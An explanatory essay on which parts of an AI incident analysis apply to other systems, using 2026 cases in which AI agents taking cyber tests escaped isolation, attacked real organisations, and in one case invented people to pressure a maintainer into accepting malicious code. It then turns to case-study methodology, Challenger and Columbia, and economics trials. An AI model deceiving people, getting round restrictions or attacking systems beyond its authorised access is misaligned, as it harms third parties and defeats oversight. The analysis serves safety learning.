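# Which parts of an AI incident analysis apply to other systems and deployments

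## What does an AI incident analysis contain, and what does it mean for a part of it to transfer?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. An incident analysis is a detailed write-up of one or a few incidents, covering what happened, why, and what should change. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers publish such analyses. Several long ones appeared in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) attacked computer systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests the agents were taking.

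Most people who read an AI incident analysis run a different model from the one that failed, or use the same model for something else. They can still learn from it, but seldom from all of it. An analysis may include a count of failures, an explanation and a recommended fix, and these can differ a great deal in how well they apply to other models and uses.

### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights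 obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 falls in between. Most of its clauses concern deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

The disagreement affects which events get recorded. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced models, caught agents trying to plant malicious code in a real software project. Nobody has found any resulting harm. The AI Incident Database lists the event, but a definition that requires realised harm would probably exclude it. The broader definition is better for learning from other people's failures. A human reviewer kept the code out of the project, but the record of what the agents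 did and reasoned would be much the same if the reviewer had been less careful.

### Three cases

All three cases that follow began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success.

AISI's own case arose while it was comparing two practice networks. The institute ran a challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped every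 run within an hour of the alert. The institute wrote up the incident in August. In October, a team there published a longer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the worst run in detail and tested other models in similar, fully simulated situations.

Anthropic's case is a set of four incidents. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional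 target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model compromised an unrelated company's application and stopped once it had worked out that the target was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company also published a much longer assessment of the first three, which retracted part of the July explanation. Anthropic produced both accounts itself, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents and is also due to review AISI's.

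The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was the largest of the three. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard hacking tasks, and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got round both restrictions. They swapped findings on an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote their own account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt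 estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to check it, but OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than if the investigations had been separate.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare these cases or the companies involved, because the field has not yet settled where one incident ends and the next begins. AISI reported one incident made up of 19 actions in 10 runs. Anthropic reported four incidents in seven runs, because it treated four attacks on the same company as one. OpenAI's single incident involved hundreds of agents. Sidhu and colleagues list how to separate incidents among the field's open problems.

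The agents also reached the internet in different ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI, which had deliberately enabled access, with Anthropic, whose models had it by accident. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier. Someone assessing the safety of their own test environment would check the access policy in the first case, the configuration in the second, and the strength of the barrier in the third.

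### What the shared setting rules out

All three cases arose in cybersecurity tests in which the models' task was to attack something. The testers had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI disabled the developers' classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. OpenAI's models ran without the company's cyber safeguards, its standard system prompts and the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions (OpenAI, 2026).

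So the cases are good evidence that these models can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often a model would do so in an office, with its safeguards on and no instruction to hack anything. UK AISI said the same about its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, which may well be right, but these incidents cannot confirm it.

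This limit is only partial, for two reasons. First, Anthropic's models had lost their outer safeguards but still had their safety training, so the incidents provide some evidence about what that training fails to prevent. Second, OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to May and to tasks unrelated to hacking. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent kept trying and eventually made a failed attempt to compromise an internal service to get outside access. This suggests that whether a task is blocked may matter more than whether it involves hacking, which would considerably widen the range of settings to worry about.

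### The five parts

Incident analyses usually follow the order of events. OpenAI's technical report, for example, covers the test environment, the early warnings, the intrusion, the response and then a plan of action. To decide what applies elsewhere, it helps to sort the same material into evidence base, methods, measurements, causal narrative and remedies.

The evidence base is the set of records the investigators worked from. For AI agents, these are mostly transcripts, which are full records of single runs that include the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, which is more than outsiders usually see.

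Methods are what the investigators did with those records. Anthropic's researchers used four. They read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They interrupted runs to ask the model questions. They examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools. They also resampled, restarting the model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with edited information, to see whether it acted differently. Anthropic published each method's weaknesses next to its description, and said it trusted the first two most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

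Measurements are the numerical results, such as AISI's 10 runs in 122. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved before the incident.

The causal narrative is the account of the steps and conditions that produced the failure, and it always goes further than the measurements. The 93% figure describes which tasks came up on the board. OpenAI's interpretation is that agents turned to riskier strategies because they rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible. Other evidence supports this, but it is open to dispute in a way that the figure is not. In UK AISI's narrative, the agent was persistent, the task was hard, the internet was open, nobody was watching the runs live, and no instruction ruled out deceiving people. A faulty prompt had also led agents in some runs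 to believe, wrongly, that no legitimate solution existed. AISI adds that the prompt does not explain everything, since agents misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

Remedies are the changes the authors propose or have already made. Some, such as AISI's tighter network controls and live monitoring of test runs, change the model's surroundings. Others change the model itself. For example, OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards its models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task turns out to be broken.

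A reader can accept one part of an analysis and doubt another. Järviniemi and colleagues report their counts plainly. They also suggest that training may have favoured models that reason their way to convenient conclusions, but they call this a hypothesis and describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how the models were trained.

### Source, target and transfer

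The source is the system and setting where the incident happened. The target is the system and setting to which someone wants to apply a finding. In AISI's worst sequence, the source is Mythos 5 on a particular practice network, with a particular prompt, internet access and no classifiers. A target can differ from the source in model, setting, or both. A part of an analysis transfers if it is still true, or still works, when applied to the target.

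Researchers distinguish between a study's internal validity, which is whether its conclusion is right about the case studied, and its external validity, which is whether that conclusion is also right about other cases.

Suppose a bakery's dough stops rising. The baker makes ten trial batches with tap water, and six fail. Batches made with cooler water all rise. The baker concludes that a new boiler has made the tap water hot enough to kill the yeast, and buys a thermometer. This conclusion has internal validity if the hot water caused the failures, rather than, say, a stale packet of yeast that happened to go into the six bad batches. It has external validity if it is also true of kitchens the baker didn't examine.

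Suppose a second bakery also has flat dough, but its tap water is barely lukewarm. The first bakery's explanation does not transfer, and the "six in ten" figure can't be used to predict what will happen there. The method behind the trial batches does transfer, because varying one ingredient at a time would find the fault in either bakery. The thermometer was bought for a problem the second bakery doesn't have, but it might still be useful there by showing that the water is too cold.

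An explanation needs internal validity, meaning it has to be correct for the original system, before it can apply to another. In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anyone who had applied the July explanation to their own systems in August would have carried over a mistake about the original system, however similar the two systems were.

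### Why "does this incident apply to us?" has no single answer

Each part of an analysis amounts to a different claim, and each claim needs different things to be true of the target.

| Part | The claim | What has to hold in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence base | These records show what took place | Comparable records exist, and investigators can see them |
| Methods | This procedure helps to show why a model acted as it did | Investigators have the access it needs, and the model responds to it in an interpretable way |
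| Measurements | The failure happened this often under these conditions | The model, task, prompt and safeguards are all similar |
| Causal narrative | These conditions together produced the failure | The same conditions are present, and the model reacts to them in the same way |
| Remedies | This change would prevent the failure or limit the damage | The weakness that the change addresses exists, and someone is able to make the change |

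Suppose a company uses Mythos 5 to maintain its billing software, with the usual safeguards on and no reason to attack anyone. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is almost no use for estimating this company's risk, because nearly every condition behind it is different. The causal narrative may be more relevant, because one factor in AISI's explanation is persistence in the face of a blocked task. Nobody at the company will ask for a break-in, but an agent there may well meet a task that it cannot finish as specified, because a file is missing or a permission has lapsed. The company would have to test whether persistence is enough to produce the behavior without the other factors. It could try resampling, if it keeps transcripts and can restart the model from the middle of one.

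Limits on network access are the easiest part for the company to adopt. They restrict what an agent can reach, whatever its reasons, so they do not depend on a correct explanation of its behaviour. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it continued to believe this after changing its explanation of why the models acted as they did.

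The answers also depend on the target. A second government institute about to run Mythos 5 on a similar practice network with the classifiers off could use AISI's 43 runs of that model to make a rough first estimate of how often it will take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of those runs, or about one in five. The overall rate of 10 in 122 would not give that estimate, because it pools seven models.

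## How can one case support a claim about other cases?

In the 1960s the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote, with Julian Stanley, that a study of a single group at a single time had almost no scientific value, but by 1975 he was defending such studies. Flyvbjerg (2006) describes this change in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* and agrees with Campbell's later view. He rejects teachers' warnings that nobody can generalise from a single case.

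Few defenders of case studies now think one case can represent a population the way a survey sample does. Defenders disagree about what one case can do instead, and about how much someone needs to know about the other cases before the studied case is useful.

### The statistical objection

A survey supports a claim about a population because the researcher picks enough people at random. Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, calculates how many respondents a yes-or-no question needs in a population of two million. The formula is z²p(1 − p)/c², where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of "yes" answers and c is the margin of error. With p at 0.5, the most cautious assumption, and a margin of five percentage points, the survey needs 385 respondents.

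One case can't establish the average for a population, and studying it more closely doesn't help. Small imagines a researcher who finds the average American of 2006, a married 36-year-old woman with a high school education and earnings of $36,911, and asks what she thinks about Turkey joining the European Union. Interviewing her for another 200 hours would bring the researcher no closer to knowing the average American's opinion.

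*Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), by the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, starts from the premise, as Munck describes it, that researchers can derive guidelines for qualitative work from the conventions of quantitative work. King and colleagues worried especially about studies with more possible causes than observations, because many explanations then fit the data equally well, just as one equation with two unknowns can have many solutions. They advised researchers to look for more observations, if necessary inside the same case, and, when studying a single community, to choose one that resembles the rest of the country. The sociologist John Goldthorpe similarly objected that comparisons of a few countries include too few cases to separate the possible causes, and that the countries are not independent evidence because they influence one another.

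Small agrees that a single neighbourhood is statistically a sample of one, but rejects the advice to look for a representative community. The sample is still one however average the neighbourhood looks, so a researcher gains nothing by seeking out an average neighbourhood. Small instead proposes that researchers stop treating the case as a sample, and borrows the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell's distinction between statistical inference (these features occur together in the population) and logical inference (this feature leads to that one, for reasons the case reveals).

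Suppose a student studying one poor neighbourhood finds that, after a crime, residents with family ties to the area organise while the others retreat indoors. If the student can trace how those ties drew people in, the student can propose that a neighbourhood's response to crime depends on how attached its residents are. This still needs testing elsewhere, but knowing how the ties drew people in gives the student a reason to expect it to hold. The student would have no such reason to conclude that most poor neighbourhoods have a lot of public cocaine use just from seeing it in this one.

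Small argues that a single case can establish outright only that something exists, such as a process or practice that nobody had noticed. This is a modest claim, but it can matter a great deal if people had assumed the thing was impossible.

### Generalising to a theory

Robert Yin, who wrote a handbook on case studies, makes a similar distinction between statistical and analytic generalisation. In statistical generalisation, researchers use a sample to draw conclusions about the population it came from. In analytic generalisation, they use a case to develop a theoretical proposition, a lesson or a working hypothesis, which they can then try out in other situations, including ones that look quite different.

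Small uses Yin's ideas to show how to test an explanation on other cases. In a hypothetical example, a psychologist finds that Black students at one university do worse on a test after hearing that it measures IQ, and suspects that fear of confirming a stereotype causes the drop. The psychologist could repeat the experiment with similar students at another university, where the same mechanism should produce the same result. Yin calls this literal replication. Repeating it with women and men, using a stereotype about mathematics, is theoretical replication, because the theory implies a particular result for a group that differs in a relevant way. By the 89th experiment, the psychologist is learning almost nothing new and has good reason to believe in the mechanism, but still has no basis for saying what share of the population it affects.

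Most of that confidence comes from the later experiments. Analytic generalisation explains how a first case can start an inquiry that ends in a well-supported general claim. It gives much less reason for confidence to someone who has to act on the first case alone.

In *The Extended Case Method*, Burawoy starts instead with an existing theory. Between 1968 and 1972, Burawoy studied Zambia's copper mines, partly while working in the industry's personnel research unit. Official figures showed Zambians moving into posts that white expatriates had held before independence. But Burawoy saw that when a Zambian became mine captain, the white predecessor often moved up to a newly created post and kept much of the old authority. The colour bar, under which no Black person gave orders to a white one, had survived the reform.

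Burawoy used the extended case method, looking for the outside forces that held this local pattern in place rather than collecting more examples to establish a general law. The unions cared more about wages than about promotions to supervisor, and the new government depended on the mines for revenue and on expatriates to run them. In this method, the researcher then uses the findings to repair a theory, here one about what happens to former colonies after independence. The case doesn't have to be typical, because the researcher applies the repaired theory, not the local pattern, to other cases. A good repair keeps the theory's core, gives a simple explanation of the facts that didn't fit, and leads to surprising predictions, some of which turn out to be right. Burawoy admits that researchers rarely manage all of this.

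Small finds the method useful for improving theories but asks what it teaches about a second case. Burawoy's demand for successful predictions is a partial answer, since a prediction has to be about something other than the case that inspired it. Without successful predictions, readers have no particular reason to trust the improved theory in another mine.

Some ethnographers reply that they were offering only theory. *What Can You Do With a Single Case?* (Pacewicz, 2022) examines several admired ethnographies and argues that the line between theoretical and empirical generalisation is untenable, and that ethnographers who set out to build theory make implicit claims about places they never studied. For example, in another project Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory and used the experience to explain why workers consent to American capitalism, which is a claim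 about more than one factory. Such claims may be right, but readers can't check them properly until someone states them explicitly.

### Choosing a case as a test

A case can also support a wider claim if the problem being studied is less likely there than elsewhere. Flyvbjerg describes an occupational medicine clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage. The clinic picked one workplace that met all the safety regulations instead of sampling many. If workers there had solvent-related damage, workers at more careless firms probably had it too.

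One case can support a claim about others if it is what Flyvbjerg calls a critical case, which can be least-likely or most-likely. In a least-likely case, a theory has a poor chance of holding, so if it does hold, that is a reason to expect it to hold more widely. Robert Michels, who thought that all organisations end up under the control of a few people, studied a grassroots organisation with strong democratic ideals and found that a few people controlled it. In a most-likely case, the theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure counts heavily against it. Goldthorpe and his colleagues used this design in the 1960s to test the idea that prosperous workers were turning middle class. They studied Luton, an industrial town with high wages and stable employment, and found a distinct working-class culture even there.

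Bennett (2022) points out in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that a theory gains very little support from passing an easy test and loses very little by failing a hard one. Bennett adds that a test's difficulty also depends on the rival theories. The best grounds for extending a theory come from a case where it weakly predicts one outcome, its rivals strongly predict the opposite, and the theory is right.

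King, Keohane and Verba were unconvinced by critical cases because few outcomes have a single cause, researchers make measurement errors, and chance affects social life. One surprising result may therefore be a fluke. The first objection applies to the solvent example. If the model workplace used an unusually toxic solvent, damage there would be little evidence of damage at firms that used milder ones, however careless those firms were.

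Another weakness is that a researcher can misjudge how hard a case is, as Flyvbjerg did in Aalborg. He chose the Danish city because rational planning had a stronger position there than anywhere else. He reasoned that if powerful interests could override the planners in Aalborg, they could do it anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he discovered that Aalborg's chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than those in other cities. The planners had faced unusually powerful opponents, so their defeat was little evidence of what would happen where business was weaker. Judging a case hard or easy requires comparing it with others, and Flyvbjerg had made that comparison when little research on local power existed.

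### Stating the conditions

Bennett's answer is a contingent generalisation, a claim that covers only cases sharing a stated combination of features. In one that Bennett sketches about epidemics, governments are more likely to quarantine whole districts instead of isolating the sick if the disease spreads through the air, the health system cannot treat many patients, and people have few ways of leaving the area. Someone applying this to a new outbreak knows to check those three conditions.

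Understanding how a cause works often shows which conditions it needs. Suppose every standard theory implies that a certain voter will choose candidate A, but she chooses B and explains that B is her sister-in-law. Her explanation is convincing, but it applies to almost nobody else. Charles Darwin also worked from a small number of species, but his explanation applies to all living things because they all have what natural selection needs, which is variation, reproduction and a selecting environment. How widely each explanation applies depends on how common its necessary conditions are.

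Bennett also answers the complaint about small numbers this way. Case-study researchers mostly reason as Bayesians, treating probability as a degree of belief and revising it as evidence comes in. In its simplest form, this means multiplying the prior odds of one explanation against another by the probability of the evidence if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The number of cases is not part of this calculation. If two explanations start out equally likely and an investigator finds a memo that is 20 times as probable under the first, the odds become 20 to 1 in favor of the first. Ten memos that fit both explanations equally well leave the odds unchanged.

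Two other arguments support the same conclusion. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) note that if a cause is something that makes a difference to the outcome, one case would be enough to identify it, provided we could observe what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers need a substitute, such as a second case that lacks the suspected cause but is otherwise similar. Foss (2009), in *Case Studies and Causal Inference*, summarises the work of the sociologist Peter Abell, who proposes that researchers explain the single case first, by weighing the evidence for each causal link, and compare cases afterwards.

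The Bayesian reply is a good defence of explaining a single case but only a partial defence of generalising from one. The voter's remark settles why she voted as she did, but not how many other voters have relatives on the ballot. Bennett acknowledges that this knowledge has to come from somewhere else. It usually comes from counting, as the statistical critics wanted, and economists have done a good deal of it by repeating the same experiment at many sites.

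### Who makes the comparison

Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln, who wrote about research methods in education, thought that the researcher who wrote a case study was the wrong person to say where else it applies. Guba (1981) adapted the usual concern with external validity to research in natural settings, and in their 1985 book they called the result transferability. The researcher knows the setting under study but doesn't know where readers may want to use the findings. The researcher should therefore provide a "thick description", with enough detail about the setting for someone who knows another one to compare the two. A research guide from the University of Connecticut calls these two settings the sending and receiving contexts. A textbook chapter published by EdTech Books adds that whether a finding transfers is an empirical question, which the researcher cannot answer alone.

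This division of labour makes sense, but it gives the reader little guidance for a hard task. Any two schools have hundreds of similarities and differences. A head teacher reading about a successful reading programme needs to know which of them matter, and a long description of the school won't necessarily help.

In *Using Case Studies in the Social Sciences*, Ruzzene (2014) argues for making case studies comparable instead of searching for typical cases. Comparability is a quality of the study, not the case. A comparable study reports the factors that mattered to the result, so that readers can check for them elsewhere. Typicality would justify generalising from a case if researchers could establish it independently. But a common way to find a typical case is to fit a statistical model to many cases and pick one close to its predictions. A researcher who can do that already knows the relationship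 across the whole population and has nothing left to generalise.

Ruzzene's example of a less comparable study is a 1991 World Bank report on programmes against malnutrition in Africa. It combined a survey with six detailed case studies and identified seven factors in success, including community participation, staff training and flexibility. The report did not explain how these factors worked together, so a planner in another country would have to check all seven and would still not know whether a programme could succeed without one of them.

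The stronger example is a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson of why Botswana had grown so much faster than its neighbours. They traced its growth to secure property rights, and those rights to five features of its history and politics. They also explained how the features worked. For instance, assemblies of adult men had limited the power of chiefs before colonial rule, and British rule was light enough for this tradition to survive. Later leaders had less to fear from economic change and less reason to obstruct it. Because they had explained how the features worked, the economists needed to compare Somalia with Botswana on only two points. British rule had been light in Somalia too, but the older institutions there encouraged conflict between factions and did not restrain rulers. That difference was enough to explain why light rule had not had the same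 effect.

### Comparing only the stages likely to differ

Ruzzene notes that this resembles comparative process tracing, a procedure that the philosopher Daniel Steel set out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, but mice tolerate far more. Researchers who want to know whether it is dangerous to people therefore have conflicting evidence from the two species.

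Steel's procedure starts with learning the mechanism in the source. For example, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that binds to DNA, and the damage can lead to a tumour. Other enzymes can neutralise the compound before it reaches the DNA.

The researcher then identifies the stages where the source and the target are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. Rat and mouse livers both produce the reactive compound, but mouse livers neutralise it much faster, so the researcher focuses on neutralisation.

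Finally, the researcher compares the source and the target only at those stages. Human liver tissue neutralises the compound slowly, so the rat is the better guide. Steel adds that if a difference early in the chain matters, it will normally show up at later stages, so comparing a late stage, such as the amount of DNA damage, can cover several earlier ones.

An obvious objection is what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the rat is a good model, one must already know that the mechanism works in much the same way in humans, and in that case the rat is unnecessary. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had used an argument of this kind against animal experiments, and it applies equally well to case studies.

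Steel replies that the procedure requires knowing something about the target, but much less than knowing the answer already. For example, a laboratory can measure how fast human liver tissue neutralises aflatoxin without exposing anyone to it. The conclusion about the target can also be weaker than the original finding. The human mechanism has to be similar enough for aflatoxin to raise the risk of cancer, but the size of the increase may well differ.

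This answers the strict form of the objection, but someone still has to judge where differences are likely, and that judgement also depends on knowing something about the target. Toxicologists can draw on decades of comparisons between species with a common ancestry, while people who study governments and companies have much less evidence. Ruzzene observes that the comparison in the Botswana study works only if the same factors combine in the same way in each country, and the economists only hint at cultural and geographical similarities that might justify this assumption. They also knew beforehand how badly Somalia had done, so their comparison could hardly have surprised them.

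### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold. Managers at NASA challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

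In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, although she had first suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. She found that the problem had started years earlier. When engineers first saw unexpected O-ring damage in 1981, they treated it as a warning, analysed it, decided that the joint had enough margin and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and returned. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

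Her explanation had two other parts. Schedule and budget pressure, along with ordinary engineering habits, made each decision look reasonable at the time (the "culture of production"). Senior people also saw conclusions without the doubts behind them, because information passed up through many layers ("structural secrecy").

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The investigation board devoted a chapter of its report to the parallels with *Challenger*.

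The core of Vaughan's account held up well. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Because the shuttles kept returning, managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. A large piece had come off the same part of the tank only two flights earlier, and NASA had kept flying. NASA was again under pressure, this time from a deadline for the International Space Station. The secrecy recurred too. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing through informal channels, and the managers who turned the request down never heard the full case for it. In both accidents, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was that someone had to prove it safe.

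Other parts of the *Challenger* analysis did not apply to *Columbia*. Knowing how cold affects rubber did not help anyone judge the danger from foam. No booster joint failed again after NASA redesigned it, but the redesign could not protect a wing. Vaughan found that managers had kept to the rules before the *Challenger* launch, but *Columbia*'s mission management team met five times in 16 days when it was supposed to meet every day. The decision was also different, because in 1986 the engineers could still have prevented the launch, whereas in 2003 the damage was done before anyone raised the alarm.

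Someone using Steel's procedure in 2002 would have looked first at what NASA had changed since 1986, because the old explanation was most likely to have stopped applying there. NASA had set up a new safety office, so it would have been useful to ask whether that office could overrule managers who had grown used to a defect. A reader of Vaughan's book could have asked this without knowing anything about foam. The board later found that the office lacked the independence to overrule them.

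But there is no record that anyone ran that test in advance, and a sceptic could press this point. NASA flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, many of them with known defects that managers had accepted. No one has counted how often accepting a defect ended badly and how often it did no harm. Almost every complicated machine operates with some known faults, so after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a warning that people had come to accept. Vaughan also gave evidence to the *Columbia* board and helped write the chapter comparing the accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not fully independent.

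The sociologist Charles Perrow explained *Challenger* differently: managers simply used their power to override the engineers, and talk of culture obscured this. His explanation fits *Columbia* about as well as the cultural one does. In Bennett's terms, evidence that is equally probable under both explanations doesn't help decide between them.

Vaughan published her account seven years before the *Columbia* accident, so she can't have tailored it to fit. The accident would have counted against her account if the board had found that managers understood the danger to the wing and hid it. But both accidents happened in the same agency, to the same type of vehicle, so *Columbia* is much better evidence that NASA had kept its old habits than that other organisations share them.

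## How far do measured effects travel between settings in economics?

Economists can check how well a finding applies elsewhere more directly than people who study single cases, because they have measured the effects of similar programmes in many places. Much of this work comes from development economics, where researchers evaluate programmes such as school meals, small loans and deworming pills. An impact evaluation estimates how much difference a programme made, usually by comparing people who got it with similar people who didn't. In a randomised controlled trial, a lottery decides who gets the programme, so any sizeable difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the programme. A good trial therefore has high internal validity, but it may still be a poor guide to what the same programme would do in another country or a neighbouring town.

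### Predicting one evaluation from others

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used a database of 635 evaluations covering 20 types of programme. Vivalt grouped studies that measured the same outcome for the same type of programme, such as the effect of cash payments on school enrolment, and tested how well their average effect predicted the result of another such study.

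The predictions were poor. Vivalt (2025), in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, reports that they have the right sign (help or harm) about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their typical error is 2.5 times the size of the average effect. If earlier studies found an average gain of four percentage points, someone who predicted four points for the next study would typically miss by about ten.

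The effects of some programmes were much more predictable. In an earlier presentation with the same title as the article, Vivalt (2019) reported that the sign of the effect could be predicted at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial literacy lessons, predictions were only slightly better than chance. One plausible reason is that a bed net stops mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while the effect of a loan depends on what the borrower does with it and on local demand.

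Two trials can also disagree when the true effect is the same in both places, because each one measures a limited sample. Vivalt attributed only 9% of the variation between results to this sampling noise. But VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* describes an analysis that modelled several trials of small loans together and put the figure at about 60%. On that estimate, loans have more similar effects in different countries than the raw results suggest. Predicting the sign of an effect is also a harsh test for a programme that does very little anywhere. If small loans barely change household income in any country, nobody can reliably predict whether the next trial will come out slightly above or below zero, but a prediction of very little effect would be accurate everywhere.

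Published results may be too high to begin with. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, describes a comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter to encourage people to take up a service. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for striking results. On that estimate, a city official who expected 8.7 points would be misled mainly by journals' choice of what to publish, and only partly by differences between the nudges.

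### One letter at 111 sites

Vivalt had to group together programmes that differed in their details, but Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) analyses 111 randomised trials of a programme that was nearly identical everywhere. In this programme, the American company Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. The trials involved 8.6 million households.

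The letter reduced electricity use at every site, but the size of the reduction varied. The average saving in the first year was 1.31%, and savings at individual sites ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, far more variation than chance would produce in samples this large.

The early results also overestimated the savings at later sites. Households at the first ten sites saved about 1.7%, and those at the next 101 saved an average of 1.26%. In an even earlier experiment, on about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, the effects were three to six times larger than at the first ten Opower sites.

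Allcott calls this site selection bias, meaning that the places that host a trial differ from the places that might use its results in ways that affect how well the programme works. Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Suppliers often started with heavy users, who had more electricity to save. Investor-owned companies mostly joined after the letter had worked elsewhere, and their customers saved less. Hardly anyone had planned to pick the most responsive regions. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 suppliers and worked with the first ten that agreed.

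Adding more trials improved the estimate only slowly. When Allcott averaged the sites in the order in which they had joined, the average did not come close to the accuracy that random selection would have achieved until the last 10 to 30 sites were included. A handful of randomly chosen sites would have given a better estimate than dozens of volunteers. A government that can decide where a pilot takes place can act on this by choosing sites at random, but a researcher who needs a supplier's permission may have to accept any supplier that agrees.

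### One contract under two employers

The Opower letter hardly varied, so most of the differences in its effect came from the customers and their surroundings. In Kenya, researchers held the place constant and varied who ran the programme.

Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, which the school could decline to renew if the teacher did badly. The Kenyan government planned to hire such teachers nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group got no extra teacher. Those in the second got a contract teacher through World Vision, an international charity, and those in the third got one on the same terms through the Ministry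 of Education.

After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were about 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without a contract teacher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools the gain was about 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

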